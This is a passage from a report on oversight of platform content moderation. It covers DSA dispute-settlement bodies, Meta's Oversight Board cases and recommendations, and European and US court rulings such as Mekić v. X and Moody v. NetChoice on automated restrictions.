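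Article 21 of the Digital Services Act doesn't allow out-of-court dispute settlement bodies to impose a binding settlement. They are not courts, and a binding ruling would let a private organisation certified in one country decide what a company must publish. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but can reject their decisions.

The DSA puts some indirect pressure on platforms to carry out these decisions. Eder and colleagues point out that platforms must publish the share of decisions they carry out, and that following the decisions is one way the largest platforms can reduce the risks they must manage under Article 35. A user can also show a well-reasoned ruling to a court, but a default decision has no such reasoning because nobody has examined the post.

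Appeals Centre Europe often doesn't learn whether platforms carry out its decisions. Of the more than 1,000 decisions it made for the three campaigning groups, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In one case from March 2026, it found that a TikTok video had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about the war in Ukraine. The video was still online in mid-April.

User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, has better data on compliance because it asks platforms for this data in a standard way. The comparison below uses its results for 2025, which Eder and colleagues report. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's growth.

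| | Appeals Centre Europe | User Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | over 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Outside its scope or otherwise inadmissible | just under half | 49% |
| Platform overturned after review | 59% | 72% |
| Decided without the content | 72% of all decisions | 66% of decisions on restricted content where the platform should have sent it |
| Platform followed the outcome | mostly unknown | 65% |

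The 65% combines very different rates for different companies. TikTok handled the content as User Rights had recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so complainants got what they wanted less often, in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and less than 7% against Meta.

User Rights and Appeals Centre Europe apply similar law to some of the same platforms, so the law alone probably doesn't explain Meta's low rate. TikTok's record shows that a large platform can cooperate with an outside body on most cases. Meta carried out the decision on the Czech photograph, but User Rights' figures suggest that this was unusual.

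Many successful complaints to User Rights never reach a ruling, because it first sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can correct its decision immediately. Platforms did so in 36% of completed cases, although one platform corrected more than half of its disputed decisions at this stage and another only about 2%. CEAH, a smaller certified body, recorded early corrections in 16 of 165 cases. Early correction is quick and cheap for everyone, but it is unclear why the platform's internal complaint system hadn't already corrected the mistake for users who had tried it.

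Other bodies have trouble getting information too. RTR, the Austrian body, found that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. OPVT had technical problems throughout 2025 with the interface for sending cases to its main platform. During 2026, platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission have been discussing common standards that might help.

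### Fees and conflicting decisions

The way these bodies are funded could bias them for or against users. Platforms pay the fees but users choose where to take their disputes, so a body that often rules for users might attract more of them and earn more money. But a body that depends on a few companies for its income and for access to content may be reluctant to annoy them.

Under the DSA, an out-of-court dispute settlement body's fees may not exceed its costs, the pay of the people who decide may not depend on the outcome, and a regulator can withdraw the body's certification. These rules deal well with the temptation to sell a particular result, but less well with a body's wish to grow, since even a non-profit may want more cases and staff.

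The published results give no clear sign of bias towards users. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the platform in 41% of the cases it reviewed and in most disputes about suspended accounts, which a body trying to please users would be unlikely to do. User Rights' higher overturn rate could reflect a more generous approach, but it could equally reflect different platforms, languages and types of dispute.

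Default decisions are easier to criticise, because they count as victories for users and require much less work than a review. The best argument for them is that without them a platform could block any dispute by withholding the content. A body could keep pressure on platforms to supply content, without misleading anyone, by always reporting default decisions separately, as Appeals Centre Europe now does in its main figures.

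With nine bodies, similar posts may also receive different rulings, and there is no higher body to reconcile them. A campaign group that submits hundreds of disputes could learn which body is most favourable and send everything there. The DSA offers some protection by letting a platform refuse to take part in a dispute if another body has already resolved one about the same content on the same grounds, but this doesn't cover different posts that raise the same question.

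A mistaken or unusual ruling does limited damage because the rulings don't bind anyone and courts can still decide the case from scratch. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions so that other bodies can see its reasoning, and several bodies have formed a network to develop common practices.

Nobody has published a measurement of how often the bodies disagree. A regulator could measure this by giving several of them the same few hundred posts, with the same platform rules and the same explanations from users. Gomez and colleagues ran a similar experiment with automated moderation, giving the same statements to 35 versions of one classifier.

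## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has committed to carrying out the rulings of its Oversight Board, whereas the European dispute bodies can't bind the platforms. Users anywhere in the world can apply to the Board, but it hears very few cases, compared with thousands at the European bodies. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, and the Board picked its first cases in October 2020. It is still the only body of its kind, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

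### Funding, members and choice of cases

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust. It can't take back money it has put in, but it decides whether to add more. In July 2022 it committed $150 million for three years, according to Meta (2022). Accounts of the next round differ. Reuters reports a commitment in 2024 of at least $30 million a year for three years, while the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) mentions a contribution of $30 million to fund operations through 2027. In May 2026 Meta added $13 million to extend funding through 2028. If the $13 million is for 2028 alone, it is about a quarter of the yearly amount promised in 2022, though the trust may also hold unspent money.

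The Board has 20 members, according to the Oversight Board (2026). Facebook chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other original members. Under the founding charter, a committee of the Board selects later candidates and the trustees appoint them. The trustees can't remove members for their rulings.

Users can appeal to the Board only after Meta has rejected their appeal. Meta can also refer cases. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 cases, eight of them from Meta, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 cases. It looks for cases that reveal a wider problem, so the share of Meta's decisions it overturns in those cases does not measure Meta's overall error rate.

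Of the 65 decisions, 32 were standard decisions with a full analysis and two were expedited. The other 31, nearly half, were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its original decision after learning that the Board has selected the case.

The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta, which must also consider whether it can apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to each one publicly within 60 days. The Board can therefore order Meta to restore a post but not to change the classifier that removed it.

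### A nudity classifier and a cancer campaign

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram as part of a national breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's rules expressly allowed this for breast cancer awareness, but a classifier trained to recognise nudity removed the post. The software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", printed on the image in Portuguese.

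Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had selected the case and the campaign was over. It then asked the Board to drop the case because it and the user no longer disagreed. The Board refused in its 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, and held that the user and the company need to disagree only at the time the company's own appeal process ends. Otherwise Facebook could have kept any embarrassing case from the Board by restoring the post. Without this ruling, the Board might have lost the 31 cases that ended in summary decisions in 2024.

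Facebook also argued that only the outcome mattered, not whether software or a person had made the decision. The Board disagreed, because software that handles context poorly will keep removing permitted posts unless people check its decisions. It added that mistakes about nudity mainly affect women, since the rules treat male and female nipples differently. It recommended that Facebook tell users when software has moderated their content, let them appeal to a person in certain cases, and improve the recognition of text in images.

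Meta changed the software in July 2021. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. Reviewers may still have removed some of them. The total is about 83 posts a day, far fewer than the 570,000 wrongful removals a day that Meta's estimates imply for the summer of 2025. But a successful appeal by the Brazilian user would have restored only one picture and left the classifier unchanged. The improvement also depended on human reviewers, whose work Meta is now handing to LLMs.

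### How a matching bank spread one mistake

Meta keeps Media Matching Service banks, which are lists of hashes of images and videos it has already judged. Depending on its settings, a bank can delete matching files, cover them with a warning screen or leave them alone. It can check new uploads or search old posts.

In September 2020 a Colombian user posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a man lying on the ground. Meta removed the post sixteen months later, when it had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it. A human reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to an image bank for criminal organisations, although Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree on each addition.

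The bank removed other copies too. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 users appealed and 210 of them (98%) won. The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost. In that appeal, Meta stopped relying on its rule on dangerous organisations and upheld the removal under its rule on violence and incitement instead. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

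Each successful appeal restored one copy of the cartoon, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, so other copies could still be removed. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but Meta had still not reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then took the cartoon out of the bank, restored the remaining copies, including those of people who had never appealed, and cancelled the penalties on their accounts.

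The total number of removals is not public. After a long process with the Board to verify it, Meta barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The number of appeals is therefore only a minimum for the number of removals. If one affected user in ten had appealed, for instance, the single wrong entry would have caused 2,150 removals.

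The Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in a comment on the case that Meta also takes part in an industry database of terrorist content (CDT, 2022). A mistake in a shared database could spread to other companies. It was unclear whether Meta kept that database separate from its own banks.

The Board recommended that Meta review a banked image again when appeals involving it often succeed, limit how long that review takes, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta built a system to detect spikes in wrongful removals. In 2025 the Board asked for a similar system for symbols linked to dangerous organisations, and Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table updated in June 2026, lists that request as "assessing feasibility".

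Banks can also fail because an entry is missing. Meta added a sexual deepfake of an American public figure to a bank after seeing press reports about it, but did not add one of an Indian public figure until the Board asked. The Board noted that relying on press reports does not help the many victims of such images who are not public figures.

### The first ruling on a disabled account

In June 2026 the Board ruled for the first time on a disabled account. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice shown a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, staff removed a post that called her a "whore". After her second, they found the two threats and disabled the account permanently.

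The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban but criticised the system behind it:

- Meta's public pages contradict each other. According to one, a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes. Another puts it at ten.
- Instagram has no temporary suspensions. Meta had restricted this account ten times, but each time it only stopped the user from broadcasting live.
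- Staff have no clear framework for deciding which threats justify an immediate permanent ban, so different reviewers could reach different results.

Most complaints about missing human oversight came from the public. The Board received more than 750 eligible comments, many from people who said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child abuse material, or that software seemed to have rejected their appeals. The Board treated these accounts as anecdotal. The case could not confirm them, because Meta's staff had imposed this ban.

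The Board had, however, seen an automated appeal before. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza. A classifier removed a video of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital, and Meta rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review. In the account decision, the Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. It wants Meta to let users give written reasons and to prioritise human review in borderline cases. It also wants banned users to keep access to the reasons for the ban and to learn what part automation played.

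The Board offered these points as guiding principles for the whole industry. The decision states that, as a pilot, it "does not include formal recommendations to Meta". This matters because Meta's promise to reply within 60 days applies to recommendations. Press reports, including Arab News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026), described the points as recommendations, as did SMEX (2026), a digital rights group that works in the Middle East and North Africa. The confusion is understandable, since the Board had announced the case as a chance to make recommendations.

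Meta welcomed the decision and noted that the Board had upheld the ban, according to a statement quoted in *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026). Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reported that it was unclear whether the company would make substantial changes.

Meta had chosen the case, one in which the ban was easy to defend. The people who wrote to the Board about mistaken bans can't bring their own cases because the Board still has no mandate to accept them. McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, hopes this will change and credits Meta for inviting the Board to look at accounts at all.

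The Board also asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and in which regions and languages. Its list omits the number of bans that platforms later reverse and any estimate of how many are mistaken, so a company could follow it completely without disclosing its error rate for account bans.

### Guidance on language models

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board published *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. In it, the Board announces research and asks for comments on matters such as when a system should send a post to a person, how to prevent bias and invented reasons, and how outsiders could audit the models. The document does not yet contain the "Key Principles for the Tech Industry" named in its subtitle.

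The Board had welcomed the potential of Meta's March plan. It thought LLMs could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages that older systems handled poorly. It also warned that LLMs misread sarcasm and coded language and might fail in a crisis. It called for independent oversight during the transition.

The Board's earlier positions suggest what its final guidance might change. In its paper on automation, the Board wrote that companies should not judge a model only by tests in English or by averages that give English too much weight. Under that rule, Meta, which claims 13% fewer mistakes, would have to give a figure for each language. The Board also wants notices to tell users whether software or a person made the decision. Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal, would then have known from the start whether software or a person had banned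 her. If an appeal must not repeat the original process, Meta would need a person or a different system to review it and consider the user's own explanation.

The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's LLM system, so it can probably learn things that outside researchers can't. But confidentiality may prevent it from publishing the most important numbers, as happened in the cartoon case.

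### How many recommendations Meta carries out

The Board's defenders put more weight on its recommendations than on its rulings, because one change to a rule or a system can affect millions of people. By its own count, the Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025, and 74% of them were implemented, in progress, or described by Meta as work it already did. The annual report breaks them down as follows; the shares are calculated from its figures.

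| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence of full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence of partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

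The rows add up to 315, and the first four come to 77%, so the figures are slightly inconsistent. Published evidence shows at least partial implementation for 34%, which is the more important number.

Meta reports a higher figure, saying that it is implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The 80% includes proposals that Meta may still reject. Meta doesn't specify whether it also includes "work Meta already does", a category that requires no change.

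Meta can mark a recommendation as complete without doing everything the Board asked. In 2021 the Board asked for figures on restricted accounts, with reasons, by region and country. The appendix to Meta's report for late 2025 lists this as implemented in part and complete, because Meta publishes such figures for EU countries in its DSA reports. Meta still doesn't publish them for other countries, and the law already requires the EU figures. The Board also wanted a survey to show that at least 75% of researchers could continue their work with Meta's new data library. Meta closed that recommendation without giving a survey result, citing improvements to the library and its own continuing contact with users.

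Some of the Board's recommendations have changed what users experience. Since 2025, people who commit a first, less serious violation have been able to avoid a strike by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million users started it in three months, and more than 80% of them finished. Meta also let people appealing hate speech removals indicate that a post was, for example, a joke or meant to raise awareness. In February 2024 it received more than 7 million such appeals, and eight in ten users added this context. The Board did not report how many more appeals succeeded as a result.

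The Board also persuaded Meta to relax its near-total ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") for people it lists as dangerous. The word had led to more removals than any other. After the change, the Board's data team counted 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. War in Lebanon and Gaza may explain some of that increase.

### Independence and power over Meta's systems

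The Board has the least influence over Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced an overhaul of its enforcement. The Board later complained that the changes "were announced hastily" (*Meta 'hastily' changed moderation policy with little regard to impact*, 2025) and made 17 recommendations in response (The Star, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). In one, the Board asked Meta to assess how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people. In June 2026, a year after Meta first replied, its table still listed this recommendation as "assessing feasibility".

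Basic safeguards can be delayed in the same way. The Board has asked Meta to stop human reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions. The Santa Clara Principles have included this requirement since 2018. Meta replied in January 2026 that it was assessing whether this, too, was feasible.

Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, answers some of these criticisms in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, arguing that the Board's continuous review keeps human judgement in a system that must rely on automation, and that Meta accepts a level of independent scrutiny that other companies have so far avoided. Turner (2026) makes a similar case for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Turner adds that, after the Board's advice, Meta told more users when a government report had led it to restrict their content, and that notification rates rose 9% on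 Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year.

With 65 decisions a year, the Board can apply human judgement to only a tiny fraction of cases. The strongest argument for it is that it can get information out of Meta. In the cartoon case it asked 26 questions, and Meta answered 24 fully and two in part. The public learned from those answers that engineers had received an alert and that the image had stayed in the bank. The 210 users who won their appeals could not have found this out themselves. By contrast, Meta has withheld the relevant content in nearly all the account disputes brought to Appeals Centre Europe.

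Meta's funding of the Board is a stronger reason to doubt the Board's future than to doubt any single ruling. The trust protects the Board from immediate punishment, and the Board was willing to criticize Meta publicly in 2025. But Meta can let the funding run out after 2028, and it can decline to extend the Board's mandate to the account bans that users complain about most.

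## Challenging an automated restriction in court

A court can hear a case without the platform's cooperation and can order the platform to disclose its files. Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, sued X over a six-day restriction on his account. He won two rulings in Amsterdam in July 2024 and largely won again on appeal in April 2026. In the United States, his claims would probably have failed before any judge considered whether X had made a mistake.

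### Six days out of the search results

On 11 October 2023, Mekić posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse images. X's detection software flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and restricted his account. X stopped suggesting his name to people who wanted to mention him, left his posts out of search results and hid them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

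X didn't tell Mekić about the restriction. He found out from other users two days later, on the day a newspaper published his opinion piece against the plan. Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025) links the restriction to his post about that piece, which would make it look like punishment for his opinions. But X later said the earlier post was the cause, and the judges accepted this.

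Mekić wrote to X at once and received an automatic reply saying that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". On 16 October X reviewed the post, decided that it did not break its rules and lifted the restriction, again without telling him. In November X answered his request for his personal data by referring him to its privacy policy. He learned which post had led to the restriction only in January 2024, from X's lawyer, after he had sued.

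### Contract law and the DSA

Mekić brought two cases and represented himself in both.

| Complaint | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X didn't deliver the service he paid for | Contract | $1.87 in damages |
| X gave no proper reasons | DSA, Article 17 | Breach found, but no order |
| X had no effective contact point | DSA, Article 12 | Order to provide one, with a penalty of €100 a day up to €100,000 |
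| X withheld his data and didn't explain the automated decision | Data protection law | Order to disclose, with a penalty of €4,000 a day |

The first three complaints went through the European Small Claims Procedure, a simplified route for cross-border claims worth up to €5,000. X objected that the case was too complex and that a new contact point would cost it far more than €5,000. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) considered only the value of Mekić's own claim, reasoning that otherwise almost any claim against a company of X's size would exceed the limit.

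Mekić paid X $9.68 a month for a premium account. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time, for any reason and without notice. The court held that X couldn't rely on these terms because they were unfair to consumers under EU law. The court accepted that stopping child abuse material would justify a restriction, but Mekić's post contained none. On this reasoning, a false positive against a paying user can be a breach of contract no matter how accurate the software is on average. A platform with narrower terms might have a better defence.

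X also argued that the DSA requires it to give reasons for restricting particular posts, but not for restricting a whole account. The court replied that hiding an account also hides its posts. None of X's messages met the DSA's requirements, and the court didn't accept the platform's size as an excuse.

But the court refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully under the DSA, because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had not claimed that the missing notice harmed him. Some accounts overstate this part of his victory. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls it the first award of damages under the DSA, to his knowledge, but the $1.87 was for breach of contract. A platform that gives its reasons only after a user sues may avoid any penalty for not giving them earlier.

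### The data protection case

A different judge at the same court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024, in Dutch) had ruled a day earlier on the fourth complaint, which was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to see the data a company holds about them. Article 22 in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them (EU Law Analysis, 2021). Automated credit scoring is a standard example.

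Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. When Article 22 applies, Article 15 also gives the person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

X argued that its decision wasn't fully automated because people had set the software's parameters. The judge rejected this argument because nobody had taken part in the decision about Mekić. A review would count as human involvement only if the reviewer had the authority to change the decision and considered all the relevant data.

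The judge also found the effect on Mekić significant because he used the account to promote himself professionally and because X might have reported him to NCMEC, an American child protection organisation. Such a report could have led to criminal complaints and even to his being refused entry to the United States. The second reason is rather weak, because X denied reporting him and the judge found too little evidence that it had.

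The court gave X a month to hand over Mekić's data and explain which factors had led to the restriction. X also had to disclose any reputation scores and labels it had given him, and the entries about him in Guano, an internal log of actions taken on accounts. X denied using reputation scores and labels, but Mekić had produced images that showed labels on some accounts. He hadn't asked for the algorithm, and the judge said he had no right to it. The judge didn't object to X restricting an account while it investigated a post, but faulted it for keeping Mekić uninformed.

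The two rulings together awarded Mekić about €619 in costs. The penalty of €4,000 a day put much more pressure on X, since refusing to comply for a year would cost it €1.46 million.

### The dispute over X's internal log

In August 2024 X offered Mekić some of the information if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused. X then asked the court to cancel or reduce the penalties, arguing that it had done all it could. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, the court found that X could comply but had chosen to provide only limited information. Mekić had told X that he wouldn't collect the penalties for the time being. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that by April 2026 he had received only about 10% of his data.

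X had released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, saying that they contained trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and considered X's objections section by section. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X couldn't explain how showing this user the labels on his own account would help anyone evade moderation. The court let X withhold employees' names. It also required X to give only the day of each automated action, not the exact time, because response times could be useful to people who run bots.

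Mekić may still not learn from the log why the software acted. Irion, Leerssen and Metikos point out in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, their expert opinion for the appeal, that such notes record results but not the logic that produced them.

The appeal ruling took effect immediately, but the Dutch government left Mekić to enforce it. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, told parliament that she saw the ruling as an application of existing law to one set of facts (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen*). The Dutch consumer and competition authority had already turned down Mekić's request to act against X. Van Bruggen confirmed that a pending civil case can count against such a request.

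The appeal ruling came two and a half years after the restriction. Mekić was also far better prepared than most users, because his doctoral research is about automated decision-making.

### What counts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would enable them to understand and challenge the decision (summarised in the Court's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

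To meet this standard, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. It doesn't have to publish the algorithm. If it says an explanation would reveal business secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The Amsterdam appeal court took a similar approach to the Guano notes.

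The EU judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, X could have told Mekić that it wouldn't have restricted his account if he had left a particular word out of his post. A platform can easily establish this if its software looks for certain words. If it uses a language model, it would have to alter the post and run the model again, because the model's own explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

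Another judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, Article 22 might apply to a platform whose reviewers almost always approve what a model recommends.

### Whether a removed post is significant enough

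Mekić's case concerned a whole account, but most moderation decisions concern a single post, and it is doubtful whether Article 22 covers those. Losing one holiday photograph, for example, would rarely meet the criteria in the EU guidelines that the Amsterdam judge cited. Under those guidelines, a decision's effects may qualify if they could significantly change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if they last a long time, or if they exclude or discriminate against people.

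In 2022 the Ghent Court of Appeal decided that Belgian courts could hear a dispute between Meta and a member of the European Parliament from the Vlaams Belang party, even though Meta's terms gave jurisdiction to Ireland. Meta had removed several of his posts, put warnings on his Facebook page and, from February 2021, limited how many people saw the page. *Shadowbanning Unveiled* (Taimur, van Den Bosch and De Hert, 2024) provides a translation of the ruling.

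In its final judgment in June 2024, the Ghent court held that the visibility restriction, unlike the removals and warnings, significantly affected the politician because he needed the page to spread his message. Meta couldn't rely on the exception for contracts because it had given him no way to contest the restriction, as Stolle (2024) explains in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*.

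The court nevertheless found the removals unlawful too, because Meta's privacy policy didn't properly tell users about automated decisions. This applied even to posts that broke Meta's rules. This finding is open to question, since the GDPR ties the duty to inform users to decisions covered by Article 22, and the court had just held that the removals weren't significant enough to fall under it. If other courts don't follow the finding, someone who loses a single post will usually have to rely on the DSA or the contract.

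Bans on whole accounts are more likely to count as a significant effect, especially when the owner earns a living from the account. Camille Hanson, the teacher whom Meta banned by mistake, had a stronger case on this point than Mekić, whose account was only harder to find for six days. She would still have had to show that no person with real authority had made the decision.

Visibility restrictions are especially hard to prove. The Belgian politician said that his restriction had continued after 2021, and his figures showed that his posts still reached far fewer people than in 2020. Meta replied that it had changed how it distributed posts across the whole platform. The court believed Meta and awarded damages only for 2021. Mekić did not have this problem because X admitted the restriction.

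### The German rule on hearing users

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result through contract law in July 2021, before the DSA existed. Facebook had removed two users' posts as hate speech and temporarily suspended their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could forbid speech that German law allows. But it ruled that Facebook had to balance its freedom to run a business against its users' freedom of expression, so its terms had to guarantee a fair procedure.

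Facebook may remove a post before hearing from the user, but must then promptly inform the user, give reasons and reconsider after hearing the user's side. Before it suspends an account, it must tell the user what it intends to do and allow a reply, though the court left room for narrow exceptions. These requirements give users more protection than the DSA's statement of reasons, which a platform can send when the restriction begins.

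Facebook's terms contained no such procedural guarantees, so the court held that the clauses on removal and suspension were invalid and that Facebook had to restore the posts, even though it considered them hateful. Forcing a company to publish such posts would be very hard to justify under American constitutional law.

### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop what they saw as the silencing of conservatives by large platforms. Texas prohibited platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida's restrictions included limits on banning political candidates. Both states also required platforms to explain individual removals to the affected users. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the laws with another industry group.

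The US Supreme Court decided the cases together in July 2024, as *Moody v. NetChoice*. It set aside the judgments of both appeals courts, one of which had ruled for the platforms and the other for Texas. NetChoice had asked the courts to strike down the laws in all their applications, but the lower courts had mostly considered products like Facebook's News Feed. They hadn't worked out whether the laws also covered services like private messaging or online marketplaces, or what effect the laws would have there.

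Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the government, applies to a moderated feed. The Supreme Court had long protected a newspaper's choice of articles and a parade organiser's choice of marchers. Kagan wrote that a platform makes the same kind of choice when it selects and ranks other people's posts under its own standards, even if it lets most posts through. She concluded that a state can't override these choices just to get a better balance of opinions. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, objected that this guidance went beyond what the Court needed to decide and wasn't binding.

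The majority left open whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without applying any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" content and the model determines what counts. The argument for protection seems stronger when staff write a detailed policy and the model applies it, as at Meta. It is weaker for the model's mistakes, since a removal that contradicts the policy hardly expresses the company's view.

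The Court dealt separately with the duty to explain removals. For each service the laws cover, judges must ask whether the required explanations unduly burden the platform's own expression. The appeals courts had disagreed about this. One thought Florida's demand for a "thorough rationale" would discourage platforms from moderating at all, while the other upheld the Texas version. Alito pointed out that platforms already give individual explanations in the EU, apparently without undue harm to their speech. That comparison is helpful but imperfect, because many of the reasons platforms give in Europe are so vague that they take almost no effort to write.

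Both cases then went back to the trial courts. In November 2024, the appeals court responsible for Texas told the trial judge to establish which companies and services the law covers, how they moderate and how much the explanations would burden them. This is slow because it requires detailed evidence about each service. In September 2024, another appeals court blocked, on First Amendment grounds, a California requirement that platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. That ruling suggests that American courts may also be suspicious of some transparency rules.

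### Why most American users lose

*Moody* is about what states may require of platforms. For an individual user who sues over a removal, the largest obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. People know it mainly as protection for platforms that leave harmful posts up, but many courts have also applied it to removals, because deciding what to take down is part of a publisher's job. A separate clause protects platforms that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable.

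A judge can therefore dismiss a case before the platform has to disclose how its software works. In Amsterdam, X had to argue over its internal log because Dutch law gave Mekić a right to his data. An American user whose case ends at this stage usually never learns whether such a log exists.

Users can't easily rely on the Constitution either, since the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. After Twitter (now X) banned Donald Trump in 2021, he sued and tried to overcome this limit by arguing that Democratic officials had been behind the ban. A federal court dismissed the suit in May 2022 because he had failed to show this, according to Fortune (2022), and he appealed. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that X had agreed to settle for about $10 million. Trump was president again by then, so the settlement is poor evidence that an ordinary user could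 win such a case.

Users can still sue for breach of contract, but platforms write their terms to give themselves broad discretion. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court rejected the claims of a writer whom Twitter had banned over posts about transgender people. The court held that Section 230 barred her contract claim and that Twitter's terms allowed it to suspend accounts for any reason or no reason. Courts have let some contract claims proceed when a company broke a specific promise, but general statements about open debate are rarely specific enough.

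In a Texas case similar to Mekić's, a paying user of X sued for breach of contract because X had blocked the user's posts. In April 2026 a magistrate judge recommended ruling that Section 230 protects X from this claim too, according to CoinGape's *Ripple CTO Emeritus Defends Elon Musk's X Amid Latest Lawsuit*. A district judge still had to review the recommendation. Paying for his account had helped Mekić in Amsterdam, because X had failed to deliver a service he had paid for.

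### Duties to explain and duties to publish

The best argument for the European approach is that users can't protect themselves from a restriction they don't know about. Someone who dislikes a platform's rules can leave, at least in theory, but Mekić would have had no reason to complain or leave if other users hadn't alerted him. He also couldn't negotiate the terms that allowed X to hide him. Only X knew what had happened, so without a legal duty to disclose restrictions, nobody could have corrected a similar mistake that X hadn't noticed.

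Defenders of the American approach fear how a government would use the power to make platforms carry speech. Under the Texas rule, a site that allowed posts condemning Nazism might also have to allow posts praising it. Officials would decide which platforms were biased, and the next government could use the same power for the opposite purpose. Lawsuits would also discourage moderation. If one in a thousand of the decisions that TikTok reversed after EU complaints in late 2025 had led to a lawsuit, the company would have faced about 7,100 cases. A smaller company might leave abusive posts up to avoid being sued.

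This is a strong argument against orders to restore posts, like those in the German cases. It is much weaker against the orders that Mekić won, which required X to tell him what it had done and give him a way to reach the company. X could still enforce its rules against child abuse material and restrict an account while it checked. An American state could probably defend a short, factual notice more easily than the Texas ban on viewpoint discrimination, though *Moody* leaves courts to decide how much explanation a state can require.

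## Removal deadlines in Germany's NetzDG and the US Take It Down Act

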